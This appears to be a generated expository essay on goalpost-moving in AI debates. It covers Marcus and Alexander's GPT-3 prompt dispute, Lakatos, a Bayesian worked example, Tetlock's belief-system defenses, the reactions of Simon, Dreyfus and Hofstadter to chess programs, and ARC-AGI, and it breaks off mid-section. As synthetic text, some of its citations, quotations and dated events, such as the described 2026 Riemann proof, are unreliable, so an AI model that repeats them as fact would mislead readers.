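# How AI skeptics and enthusiasts reinterpreted results they had not predicted

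## What goalpost-moving is and how to test for it

People have proposed tests for machine intelligence since at least 1950, and have disagreed about what the results mean for nearly as long. Goalpost-moving means changing the standard after seeing the result. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) are accused of it when they ask for more after each success, and promoters when they settle for less after a disappointment. The accusation is sometimes fair, but at other times the accused person has learned something about the test or never held the standard in question.

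A dispute from June 2022 is typical. In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published a list of sentences that GPT-2, OpenAI's text-predicting program, completed badly. For example, given two trophies on a table and then one more, it put the total at five. Marcus took such failures as a sign that the field should consider approaches other than training bigger programs on more text. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of the failed prompts on an advanced version of GPT-3, a larger successor. He reported in *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, that it got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. He also tried six prompts that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had used in August 2020 to expose the original GPT-3's failures, and gave the newer version a score of four and a half. Alexander saw a cycle in which critics name a task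 that supposedly needs true intelligence, a bigger program does it, and the critics find a slightly harder task and start again.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus agreed that several of his and Davis's 2020 examples no longer worked, but denied that anything general had changed. The two had sorted the examples into six areas, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he held that the newer programs were still weak in all six. "The overall goalposts have remained the same," he wrote, and he said they were set out in *Rebooting AI*, a 2019 book that he and Davis had finished before they heard of GPT-2.

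### Skeptics, enthusiasts and the two directions

On a given claim, a skeptic expected AI to do less or thinks a result shows less, while an enthusiast expected more or thinks the result shows more. The same person can be a skeptic on one claim and an enthusiast on another. Marcus, for example, is a skeptic about language models (programs trained to predict text) when they work alone. In the same reply he spoke well of a hybrid that joins a language model to symbolic reasoning, so he is an enthusiast on the claim that hybrids will reason better.

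An enthusiast may also dislike where AI is heading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, is an enthusiast about the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called it the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

Goalpost-moving means replacing a stated standard with a stricter or looser one after the result is known, without admitting that the old standard was met or missed. If someone announces that a model passed her test, but that she now thinks the test was a bad one and has a better one in mind, she is revising her standard openly. That isn't goalpost-moving, whether or not the revision is a good one.

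Skeptics are usually accused of raising the bar. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* invited that accusation by responding to the Riemann result with what their publisher billed as a "radical new definition" of proof. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what they had written about proof before. In the AI effect, a whole culture raises the bar in the same way, by no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

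Enthusiasts lower the bar, usually to declare a success. This often leads to an overclaim, a public statement that a result shows more than its evidence supports. Alexander came close to this in 2022. GPT-3 failed a prompt about where a man's keys were after he left them in a pub, so Alexander rewrote it as a plain question and got the right answer. But he marked the original as a failure, printed both versions and gave his score as a range. If he had reported only the rewritten prompt, he would have moved the goalposts.

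### Why a standard may fairly change

People use tests to judge abilities they cannot observe directly. A test works as long as having the ability is the only practical way to pass. That is often a safe assumption for people, because someone who can hold a conversation can usually do many other things as well. But a machine may find an easier way to pass without the ability, and the test's designers may not learn that this is possible until a machine has done it.

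The Turing test is the standard example. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a version with five-minute conversations. Judges picked GPT-4.5, which was told to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, which is far more capable than ELIZA but ran without the persona instruction, 21% of the time.

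If a modern model and a simple script from the 1960s score about the same, as in that last pair of numbers, the test is measuring manner more than intelligence. The Oxford philosopher Peter Millican told Communications of the ACM that ELIZA had shown it was much easier to deceive people than anyone had thought, and that this somewhat undermines Turing's test. So a person who said in 2025 that the pass showed little about general intelligence was drawing on a problem known for decades. Marcus said roughly this in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* and pointed to similar headlines from 2014. He also granted that the programs now taking the test are better AI systems than the earlier ones.

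Passing a test still matters after people decide the test is less important than they thought. The ability to pass for a person has consequences, even if it is not the ability Turing's readers had in mind. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, Jones concluded that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human.

A test can turn out to be flawed when a model fails it, just as it can when a model passes. One of Marcus's prompts from 2020 had a speaker say that he grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and then name the language he spoke fluently. Marcus wanted "English". The newer GPT-3 wrote "Spanish", and Alexander thought this was the better answer because Americans who grew up speaking English rarely tell one another that they are fluent in it. His objection to the question was reasonable, but it also helped his side, and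 he made it after seeing the answer. Disputes like this need a way to distinguish good revisions from convenient ones.

### Four tests

Four questions do most of that sorting, and they apply to skeptics and enthusiasts alike.

- Prior-record test: did the person state this caveat or standard before the result was known?
- Symmetry test: would the person have raised the same objection had the result gone the other way?
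- New-prediction test: does the revised view predict something new that could turn out false?
- Proportion test: does the caveat shrink the change of mind by as much as it deserves, or cancel it altogether?

The prior-record and new-prediction tests grew out of a debate in the philosophy of science about when a scientist may keep a theory that the evidence seems to contradict. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if its holder will say in advance what observation would refute it. Imre Lakatos replied in a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), that good scientists have never behaved like this. He said that when they meet a contrary fact, they call it an anomaly and either explain it with a hypothesis that saves the theory or get on with other work.

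Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes over time. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members will not give up, and around it a "protective belt" of supporting assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Newton's followers did this constantly. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, they would question their assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or suppose that an unseen planet was pulling on it. The second adjustment is more than an excuse because it gives the unseen planet a position and a mass, so astronomers can look for it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it predicts novel facts in this way, as Edmond Halley did when he calculated the return of a comet that came back after both he and Newton were dead. In a degenerating programme, the adjustments only accommodate known facts. His example was Marxism, whose followers explained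 the revolution in backward Russia and the uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague with hypotheses "cooked up after the event".

The dispute over language models has the same structure. The skeptic's hard core might be that text prediction alone cannot yield understanding, and the enthusiast's that more scale will fix whatever is wrong. Around each core sit assumptions about how the prompts were worded, what the training data contained and whether the test was any good. One such assumption is that a model passed because its makers had trained it on the test questions. This merely accommodates the pass unless it comes with a forecast that scores will drop on new questions of the same kind, which makes it testable, like the unseen planet. Alexander ran this check in 2022 by trying a similar prompt of his own alongside each of Marcus's, and found no sign that OpenAI had patched in the published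 examples.

The new-prediction test can be applied to both Alexander and Marcus. Alexander had claimed that the next model corrects each failure Marcus lists within a year or two. He said the same of the visual mistakes made by DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and agreed to a bet on them with a reader. Marcus forecast that he and Davis would need only a day to find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model had basically the same architecture with more data. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that had defeated GPT-3. That result bears out Alexander's forecast but doesn't test Marcus's, which was about finding new failures.

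Still, Marcus's forecast was harder to prove wrong. He predicted "lots" of failures without giving a number, and he allowed in advance that glaring errors might become rarer and that breaking the model might take three paragraphs instead of one. Enough probing will turn up mistakes in almost any system or person. He could have made a bolder forecast by specifying a failure rate, or a set of newly written questions, under the six headings, that each successive model would go on failing.

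Lakatos thought that a research programme may need decades before it starts to predict anything. In his view, it isn't dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to turn it around, as long as people keep the record public. This is why the prior-record test matters even though nobody can list every caveat in advance. It isn't wrong to think of a good objection only after seeing the result, but the objection then has to pass the other three tests.

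### Symmetry and proportion in numbers

The symmetry and proportion tests come from probability theory, and one example serves for both. Suppose someone is 80% sure that current models lack a certain ability. She thinks that a model without the ability would have a 5% chance of passing a given test, by luck or by some shortcut, and that a model with it would have a 60% chance. A model passes. Bayes' rule gives her new degree of belief that models lack the ability:

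(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.04 / 0.16 = 25%

In 1,000 situations like hers, the model would lack the ability in 800 and pass anyway in 40 of those. It would have the ability in the other 200 and pass in 120 of them. So 40 of the 160 passes, or a quarter, would come from models that lack the ability.

Now she learns that the model had trained on similar items. A model without the ability could then pass much more often, say 30% of the time instead of 5%. The same sum becomes 0.24 / 0.36, and her belief falls from 80% to 67% instead of 25%. The caveat was a good one, and it removed most of the result's force, but not all of it. To remain at 80%, she would have to believe that training on similar items makes a model without the ability exactly as likely to pass as a model with it. Anyone who dismisses the result entirely is making that strong claim, whether or not they notice.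 If the model then scores at least as well on fresh items, she has to lower the 30% estimate, and her belief with it.

The same arithmetic applies to enthusiasts, but in the opposite direction. Someone might be 80% sure that a new model has an ability, and expect a model with the ability to fail a test 5% of the time and a model without it to fail 60% of the time. If the new model fails, their confidence should drop to 25%. Badly worded prompts might make a model with the ability fail 30% of the time, in which case their confidence should drop only to 67%.

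The symmetry test follows from what would have happened to the skeptic's belief if the model had failed. With the original numbers, it would have risen from 80% to about 90%. Before the test, she gave the model a 16% chance of passing and an 84% chance of failing. Her average belief after the test, weighted by those chances, is the 80% she started with (0.16 × 25% plus 0.84 × 90.5%). This holds for any choice of numbers. Nobody can expect a test to raise or lower their belief on average, so if a pass would leave it unchanged, a failure must too. A skeptic who would have cited a failure as evidence for her view must therefore accept a pass as some evidence against it.

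The two shifts need not be the same size. A failure she expected shifts her confidence by ten points, while a pass she didn't expect shifts it by 55. A caveat can also legitimately affect one result more than the other. Suppose training on similar items helps capable models as well, raising their chance of passing from 60% to 80%. A pass then lowers her confidence to 60%, and a failure raises it to 93% because a capable model is less likely to fail with that help. The test rules out only objections that someone raises against unwelcome results but not against welcome ones.

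People are prone to goalpost-moving. Kunda (1990), a review of research on motivated reasoning, distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal choose the methods of reasoning that seem most appropriate to the problem, while people with a directional goal choose the ones most likely to produce the conclusion they want. Those methods may still be respectable, so the bias is hard to spot from any single argument.

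Alexander's retest was also lopsided, though probably not by design. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, report that their original 157 tests produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Alexander retried six prompts, all of them failures. Davis pointed out that retesting only failures can show improvement but never decline. It will even show improvement in an unchanged model, because these programs vary their answers from run to run. If the original results were pure chance, which is an extreme assumption, an unchanged model would have got nearly three of the six right the second time. Alexander's four and a half is better than that, but much less striking than a rise from zero. When Davis ran the newer version on the full set, he found a far smaller gain, and some answers were worse than before.

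### Tetlock's belief-system defenses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years studying what experts do when their forecasts fail. He recruited about 280 forecasters, according to Cato Unbound, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each expert got a question with three possible outcomes and divided ten points among them by how likely each seemed. A question might ask whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election. Tetlock scored the answers once the outcomes were known. On the whole, the experts did barely better than someone who gives every outcome one chance in three, and worse than simple rules that extrapolate from the recent past.

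Tetlock also went back to the experts who had been wrong. His chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* covers studies that followed experts' reactions in real time as events confirmed or contradicted their forecasts. Many of those who had been wrong changed their minds little, and Tetlock called the reasons they gave belief-system defenses. His papers of the late 1990s listed five of these defenses, and his 2005 book listed seven. The right-hand column gives invented examples of each from disputes about AI.

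| Defense | How it might sound in a dispute about AI |
|---|---|
| The conditions of the forecast did not hold | "I meant language models alone, and this one had other tools" |
| An outside event upset it | "A chip shortage held the companies back" |
| It almost happened | "The model missed the threshold by two points" |
| Only the timing was wrong | "Human-level AI is still coming, a few years late" |
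| The subject is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast this field, so my miss means little" |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn too early than too late" |
| The improbable happened | "I gave it one chance in ten, and this was the one" |

Every one of these defenses can be true, as Tetlock himself said, and his experts sometimes had good grounds for them. People who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would grow more authoritarian pointed out that hardliners attempted a coup in 1991 and nearly succeeded. Marcus could also fairly use the defense at the top of the table, because he had limited his 2022 forecast to models with basically the same architecture as GPT-3. It is open to dispute whether the reasoning models that followed, which check their own work before answering, fall within that limit. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* argues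 that they are still language models underneath, with extra training on top.

The experts used these defenses in a self-serving way. They used them more when they had been more confident in their forecasts. Those who used them mostly kept their confidence, while those who missed and offered no defense lowered it. Experts who called their own forecast a near miss almost never made the same allowance for a rival whose prediction had failed, which fails the symmetry test. Many also remembered giving the actual outcome higher odds than they had, so the prior-record test has to rest on documents, not memory. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to give credit for near misses and right mistakes, the weaker forecasters still trailed the others.

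He could predict fairly well who would behave this way. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called people who extend one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and people who combine many small and conflicting ideas foxes. When an outcome surprised them, foxes moved their estimates about 59% as far as Bayes' rule prescribed from their own stated odds, and hedgehogs moved theirs 19% as far. In some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. In the example above, where the prescribed fall is from 80% to 25%, a fox would stop at about 48% and a hedgehog at about 70%. The hedgehog's estimate is close to the 67% of a person who has a sound caveat about the training data. An observer who saw only the final estimates couldn't tell these two people apart, and would have to ask when the caveat first appeared and what it predicted.

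Foxes are especially prone to assigning too much total probability when a question is split into detailed scenarios, which matters for the proportion test. Tetlock had some experts estimate the chance that Canada would break up, and then split the question into many such scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58 across the experts and 2.09 among foxes. Each scenario sounded plausible once it was described. In the same way, a list of ways a model might have passed without real ability (leaked questions, a lucky run, hidden human help, an easy grader) can create more total doubt than is warranted.

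Whole camps can move the goalposts together. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that neither American liberals nor conservatives foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union. Liberals had expected Ronald Reagan's hard line to drive the Soviets into retrenchment, and conservatives had expected no change at all. Afterwards, nearly everyone felt vindicated. Nobody can rerun the 1980s to settle that dispute, but most excuses about AI results are fairly easy to check because anyone with access to a model can give it new questions.

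### Treating a camp as one person

A sentence like "Skeptics said machines would never do X, and now they say X doesn't count" often combines the views of different people. Alexander's account of the cycle, for example, starts with one person, "usually Gary Marcus", exposing the failures, but two steps later it has "objectors" looking for harder tasks. Some of those objectors may never have cared about the earlier tasks.

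A camp can seem to move its goalposts even when none of its members do. Imagine 100 skeptics and five tests of rising difficulty, with 20 people committed to each test as the one that would convince them. When a model passes the easiest test, 20 people say they were wrong and stop writing about the limits of AI, while the other 80 continue. By the time the model has passed four tests, only 20 skeptics are still arguing. They have said the same thing from the beginning, but a reader who follows "the skeptics" as a group gets the impression that their standard rose four times. The same can happen with enthusiasts. Those who promised human-level AI by a date that has passed fall silent or change their minds, and people who predicted later dates become the most prominent voices, so "the enthusiasts" seem to have postponed their prediction again.

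The opposite confusion is to treat one person as representative of everybody. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus complained that the journalist Casey Newton had written an essay on AI skepticism largely aimed at him. Even a complete refutation of Marcus would not refute a skeptic who holds different views for different reasons. Tetlock avoided both confusions by collecting numbers from each forecaster separately and comparing people only with their own earlier answers. Anybody who accuses someone of goalpost-moving can do a rougher version of this by quoting what that person said before and after the result.

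### When fixing the flaw is not enough

Even when the test covers a single critic with a clear record, the critic can reply that he pointed out a flaw without promising to be satisfied when someone fixed it. Alexander made this case on his opponent's behalf, using the example of ELIZA, which will greet a user afresh if he types "Hello" an hour into the conversation. If a critic mentions this and a programmer releases an ELIZA 2.0 that notices the oddity, the critic can still justifiably say that the program has nothing like human intelligence.

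The reply rests on a difference between the two claims. Calling a system generally intelligent means saying that it can handle an enormous range of tasks, so one clear failure on an easy task counts against the claim. Fixing that failure removes only that objection. Since nobody has a finite list of what human intelligence includes, critics can keep raising new failures for a long time without contradicting themselves, provided the tasks matter.

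For the reply to work, the critic should have presented the flaw as part of a wider problem when he first raised it, and that problem should still appear in new examples. In June 2022 Marcus could meet both conditions. The six headings had been on record since 2020. And when adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt became a popular new way to improve GPT-3's reasoning, Davis made it fail on his first try by asking when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. The model answered nine months, the time it takes for a new cow to be born.

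It also matters how much the critic concluded from the flaw. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, Marcus objected that Alexander had portrayed him as claiming that GPT's failures "prove" purely statistical AI to be a dead end. The objection is fair, since in 2020 he had called GPT-2's record a clear sign that it was time to consider other approaches. That is much weaker than proof, but it still treats the failures as evidence. He had used the trophies and the other items to cast doubt on training bigger models on more text, and that same method then produced models that got many of them right. His doubts therefore lost some of the support the failures had given them. In his reply, Marcus granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly, but he conceded nothing about the method, writing that there had been "zero qualitative change". On the proportion test, this is the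 weakest part of his answer.

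## How earlier successes such as chess were reclassified

The argument over whether a computer could become the world's best chess player lasted forty years and is now over, so we can check both sides' forecasts. The enthusiasts were wrong first. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a lecture he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the main passages. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

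### What Simon did with a forecast that came true late

By the end of 1967 no computer had come near the chess title or proved an important new theorem. The chess program that Simon and Newell wrote with their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost its last official game in 1960, in 35 moves, to a ten-year-old novice. The philosopher Dreyfus reported that loss in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He also examined a claim by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The program had proved the elementary theorem about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, and Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300.

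Other enthusiasts relaxed the standard for success around the time of the deadline. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT defended the chess prediction as a reasonable statement of a "possible goal for the near future", although Simon had said that it would happen by a set date. In 1968 the British researcher Donald Michie wrote that machines could already play at championship level. Dreyfus (1992) quotes both men in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In a passage dating from the book's first edition in 1972, he rates the computer as a class C amateur at best.

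IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. The theorem forecast had certainly come true by November 2026, with the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Simon lived to see the chess result and defended his forecast. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, he noted that he had been off by a factor of four. In an interview compiled from his earlier statements and reposted to a computer-chess forum (Michael Vox, *Article*, 2003), he says that the early machines were too slow. When a computer scientist asked him by email for the reference (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again.

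Tetlock heard the same defenses from his experts, who said that only the timing was wrong or that they had made the right mistake. The prior record gives little support to the defense that machines were too slow, because the predictions included no condition about hardware. In the same lecture, Simon said that any large high-speed computer could be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning. The deadline also has to count, since Simon would surely have claimed the date as part of his success if a program had won the title in 1967.

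Simon was more candid about the method. He and Newell had expected chess to fall to heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program look at a few promising moves, as people do. In February 1996, when Deep Blue had just won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, Simon told the New York Times he had not understood that brute force would be what brought computers level with people. The Spokesman-Review reprinted the report as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. His admission was a bigger concession than being late, because the forecast came from a theory of how thinking works, and a champion that searches on a vast scale supports that theory much less than one that plays as he expected.

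After the 1997 match, Simon shifted his emphasis. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argue that chess knowledge explains most of the machine's improvement since 1996. IBM had doubled Deep Blue's speed, but searching one half-move deeper took four or five times the work, because the program had four or five continuations to consider at each further half-move. Doubling the speed therefore deepened the search by at most about half of one half-move. Yet grandmasters saw a change in the quality of its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position.

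It's a good argument, but it explains one year's progress and doesn't overturn the 1996 concession. Deep Blue still examined at least 100 million positions a second, while Simon and Munakata doubted that a human player ever searches more than 1,000 branches to choose a move. They also predicted that pattern recognition would gradually replace brute-force search as the main tool for building strong systems, a forecast that could have failed but has held up well. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and beat a leading conventional program while examining far fewer positions. Simon therefore passes the new-prediction test but fails on proportion, because his chess forecast came true thirty years late, by a method he had not expected, and so was not highly successful.

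### Dreyfus and the program that beat him

People still misquote Dreyfus, a prominent skeptic of the period, on chess. *MacHack Attack*, on chess.com, repeats the popular story that he declared no program could beat a ten-year-old. This looks like a garbled version of his report that one program had lost to a ten-year-old. He actually wrote in 1965, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added that Simon's deadline was only two years away.

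Around 1967, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which won easily. A computing newsletter printed the game with no comment except Dreyfus's earlier line that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of 1965, and he repeated this in his book.

Dreyfus was right about the sentence itself, but Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, pointed to the rest of the 1965 paper, in which Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and held that people could program digital computers for only two of them. He argued that significant progress in the other two would have to wait for a different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only existing prototype. He placed checkers in a programmable area and chess in one that was not.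 Papert asked whether, if a digital computer behaved intelligently tomorrow, Dreyfus would say that his denial had still been true when he made it.

Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 account of his loss to the chess program MacHack treated the program's defeats as support for his theory but did not count its wins against it. In 1965 he had taken the poor play of chess programs, and their lack of progress, as signs of a deep limit. After MacHack beat him, he described himself as a rank amateur and the program's record as a limited success. When MacHack then lost all its tournament games for two years, he wrote that this was just what one would expect, given the limitations of digital computers.

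Dreyfus dealt with computer chess better in the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*. By then a program called CHESS 4.5 had won a section of one American tournament with five wins and no losses, and had gone on to win the Minnesota Open. Dreyfus called the results unexpected and said that they required "a reexamination" of how people and computers play. He noted that CHESS 4.5 searched about three million positions, while a master considers fewer than 100 moves, and he asked how far search alone could make up for a sense of strategy. He also predicted that wherever expertise rests on experience, some human experts would continue to outperform the best programs. This prediction was testable, and in chess it turned out to be false.

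In the same edition, Dreyfus now grouped CHESS 4.5 with programs for narrow fields in which what is relevant is settled in advance, and wrote that his 1972 edition had predicted progress in such fields. He did not mention there that his 1965 paper had put chess outside this group. Unless he acknowledged the change elsewhere, he moved the goalposts, and this is a better reason to criticize him than the sentence about amateur chess.

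In 1992 Hubert Dreyfus described his work since 1965 as a case against the kind of AI that gives a computer facts and rules, an approach he called a degenerating research program in Lakatos's sense. That judgment has held up. But his 1965 claim was about digital computers in general, and the neural networks that overtook rule-based AI run on digital computers. He had, however, left open the possibility that a complex enough neural network could learn, in a note to his book's main text.

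### Hofstadter decides that chess does not need thought

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether chess programs would ever be able to beat anyone, and answered no. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to discuss poetry. He labeled this a speculation and warned that his opinions might change.

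By February 1996, Douglas Hofstadter had changed his view of chess. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings." He had once ranked chess with the arts as a creative pursuit, but now placed it below music and literature, which he thought required a soul. He said he would find it terrible if a computer produced either at an artistic level.

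This clearly fails the prior-record test, since he had written the opposite in 1979. But he admitted it more than a year before Kasparov lost a match, so he wasn't moving the goalposts. The problem is how much he revised his views. A narrow program's success at chess refuted his old view, and he could have concluded either that the program was thinking in some way or that chess needs no thought. He chose the second and didn't change his view of machines. His own comparison doesn't require that conclusion, because an airplane that doesn't flap its wings is still flying. Simon, in the same report, said that there are different types of thinking and that Deep Blue was doing one of them.

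If Hofstadter had been wrong that only a general intelligence could master chess, he also had less reason to trust his new standard, that only a being with a soul could write good music.

Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author, defended Hofstadter with an argument that fails the symmetry test. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, Davis grants that Deep Blue had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's 1979 speculation. He then says the match proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and finding where the machine was weak. Even if a later program overcame this ability, he adds, the essential point would remain. Davis thus took Kasparov's win as proof of Hofstadter's view but would not have counted a loss, which came the next year, as evidence against it.

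Hofstadter's interest in how human minds work gave him a long-standing reason not to be impressed by chess programs. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), quoting a profile of him, describes how he drifted out of a field focused on getting machines to perform by any available means. Still, in 2007 he said he wouldn't have predicted that such a boring kind of program would beat the world champion, and that progress was a little faster than he had thought.

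Language models changed Hofstadter's view much more. In 2022 he was still publishing absurd answers from GPT-3 as evidence that it had no idea what it was saying. But in a 2023 interview he accepted the successes of newer models as evidence against his view, saying that they had shaken some of his core beliefs and that he expected AI to eclipse people soon.

### The AI effect, and the case for reclassifying chess

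Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called the wider pattern an "odd paradox". Once researchers solve a problem, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, other fields absorb the solution, and AI is left with the unsolved problems. The computer scientist Larry Tesler's version is usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", and Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* seventeen years before he reclassified chess. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said instead that people call something mere computation once they understand how it works.

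The difference between Tesler's and Brooks's versions of the AI effect matters when someone uses the effect as an accusation. In Tesler's version, people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence only because a machine has done it, which is never a good reason, while in Brooks's version they stop because they have learned something about the method, which can be a good reason if the method turns out to be narrow.

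Deep Blue's ability was narrow. Davis pointed out that the program could only produce the next move. It could not learn, and it could not say what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square will ever reach a white one. Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so a fast enough search can make up for much missing understanding. Searching through moves did not enable computers to follow a children's story. Chess therefore had the same flaw as the Turing test, because a machine could do well at it without the wider ability it was meant to reveal. Comparisons between the Riemann proof and Deep Blue also turn on whether a method works on other problems.

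This reply justifies giving chess less weight, but not ignoring it. Deep Blue showed that expert performance in a hard intellectual field was possible without general intelligence, which Hofstadter had denied. That result is relevant to any other field where a machine can check its options quickly. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) is a better example of how to respond. After the 1996 match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. He began the piece by admitting that he had been wrong, and only then turned to the people who were rushing to say that Deep Blue was not intelligent.

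Some of those people had never set chess as a standard. The philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator in 1996 and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. He had long argued against mechanical thought, so he wasn't changing his test, though his view meant that no chess result could count against it. The forecaster Paul Saffo was more open about replacing the test. He asked "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without being audited.

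### Santoro and Monin's experiments

Anecdotes about famous people can't show whether news of AI progress causes anyone to change standards. The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested a related idea in a 2023 paper reporting five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted 20 human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those that seem distinctively human, such as humor, personality and having beliefs. Raters thought humans were more capable than AI on all 20, but only slightly on the shared attributes and much more on the distinctive ones.

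In the main experiment, as Stanford GSB describes it, researchers split about 800 people into two groups. One read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes higher than the other group did, but they did not rate logic, language and other attributes shared with AI any lower.

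That second result limits how far the experiment supports McCorduck's account. Participants gave more weight to the traits machines lacked, but they didn't give less weight to the traits machines had. They were also judging what makes someone human, not what counts as intelligence. Santoro and Monin's summary gives the direction of the shift but no effect size, so readers can't determine from it whether the change was large enough to matter in an argument about AI.

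The experiments show even less about experts. They compared groups who had read different articles, and did not follow people who, like Hofstadter, had named a standard and then seen a machine meet it. An expert may be more attached to an old standard than a casual reader, or may know a good technical reason to drop it. The experiments also took place before ChatGPT was widely known, and using such a program may affect people differently from reading about one. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a developmental psychologist who blogs as pilyoung describes a later study in which people exposed to ChatGPT came to doubt that the human mind is unique, even in its capacity to feel.

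## The ARC-AGI scores, December 2024 to 2026

The chess computer Deep Blue won largely by searching fast. The computer scientist François Chollet wanted a test on which neither speed nor practice would help much. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a person or machine acquires new skills, according to Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*. To measure it, he made a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC.

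Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple invented example, the first grid of every pair has several green shapes on a black background. In the second grid, the L-shaped ones are blue and the U-shaped ones are red, whichever way they face. The solver then has to recolor a new grid of green shapes, some of them upside down. To do this, the solver only needs to know what a shape is and that turning it doesn't change it.

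The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell admired the test for its assumptions, which *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (Mitchell, 2024) takes from Chollet's paper. A solver should need little or no training on such puzzles and should be able to infer the rule from one to four demonstrations. Chollet also suggested that an intelligent system might limit its use of computation. He made 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 200 of them private. People solved an estimated 85% on average, while GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

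Chollet's theory about these low scores was that a language model stores millions of small programs absorbed from human writing, and that a prompt makes it retrieve one and run it. On this view, the model can become very skilled at familiar tasks, but it can't put together a new program for a task unlike any it has encountered. In June 2024 he discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast why language models struggled with ARC, how skill differs from intelligence, and whether progress would come from combining neural networks with program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs.

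### Whether Chollet promised to call a passing system AGI

That same month Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest with a $600,000 grand prize for a program that scored 85% on the private puzzles. They also renamed the test ARC-AGI to distinguish it from others called ARC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the ARC Prize organization defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Mitchell pointed out that the new name gives the impression that solving the puzzles amounts to AGI.

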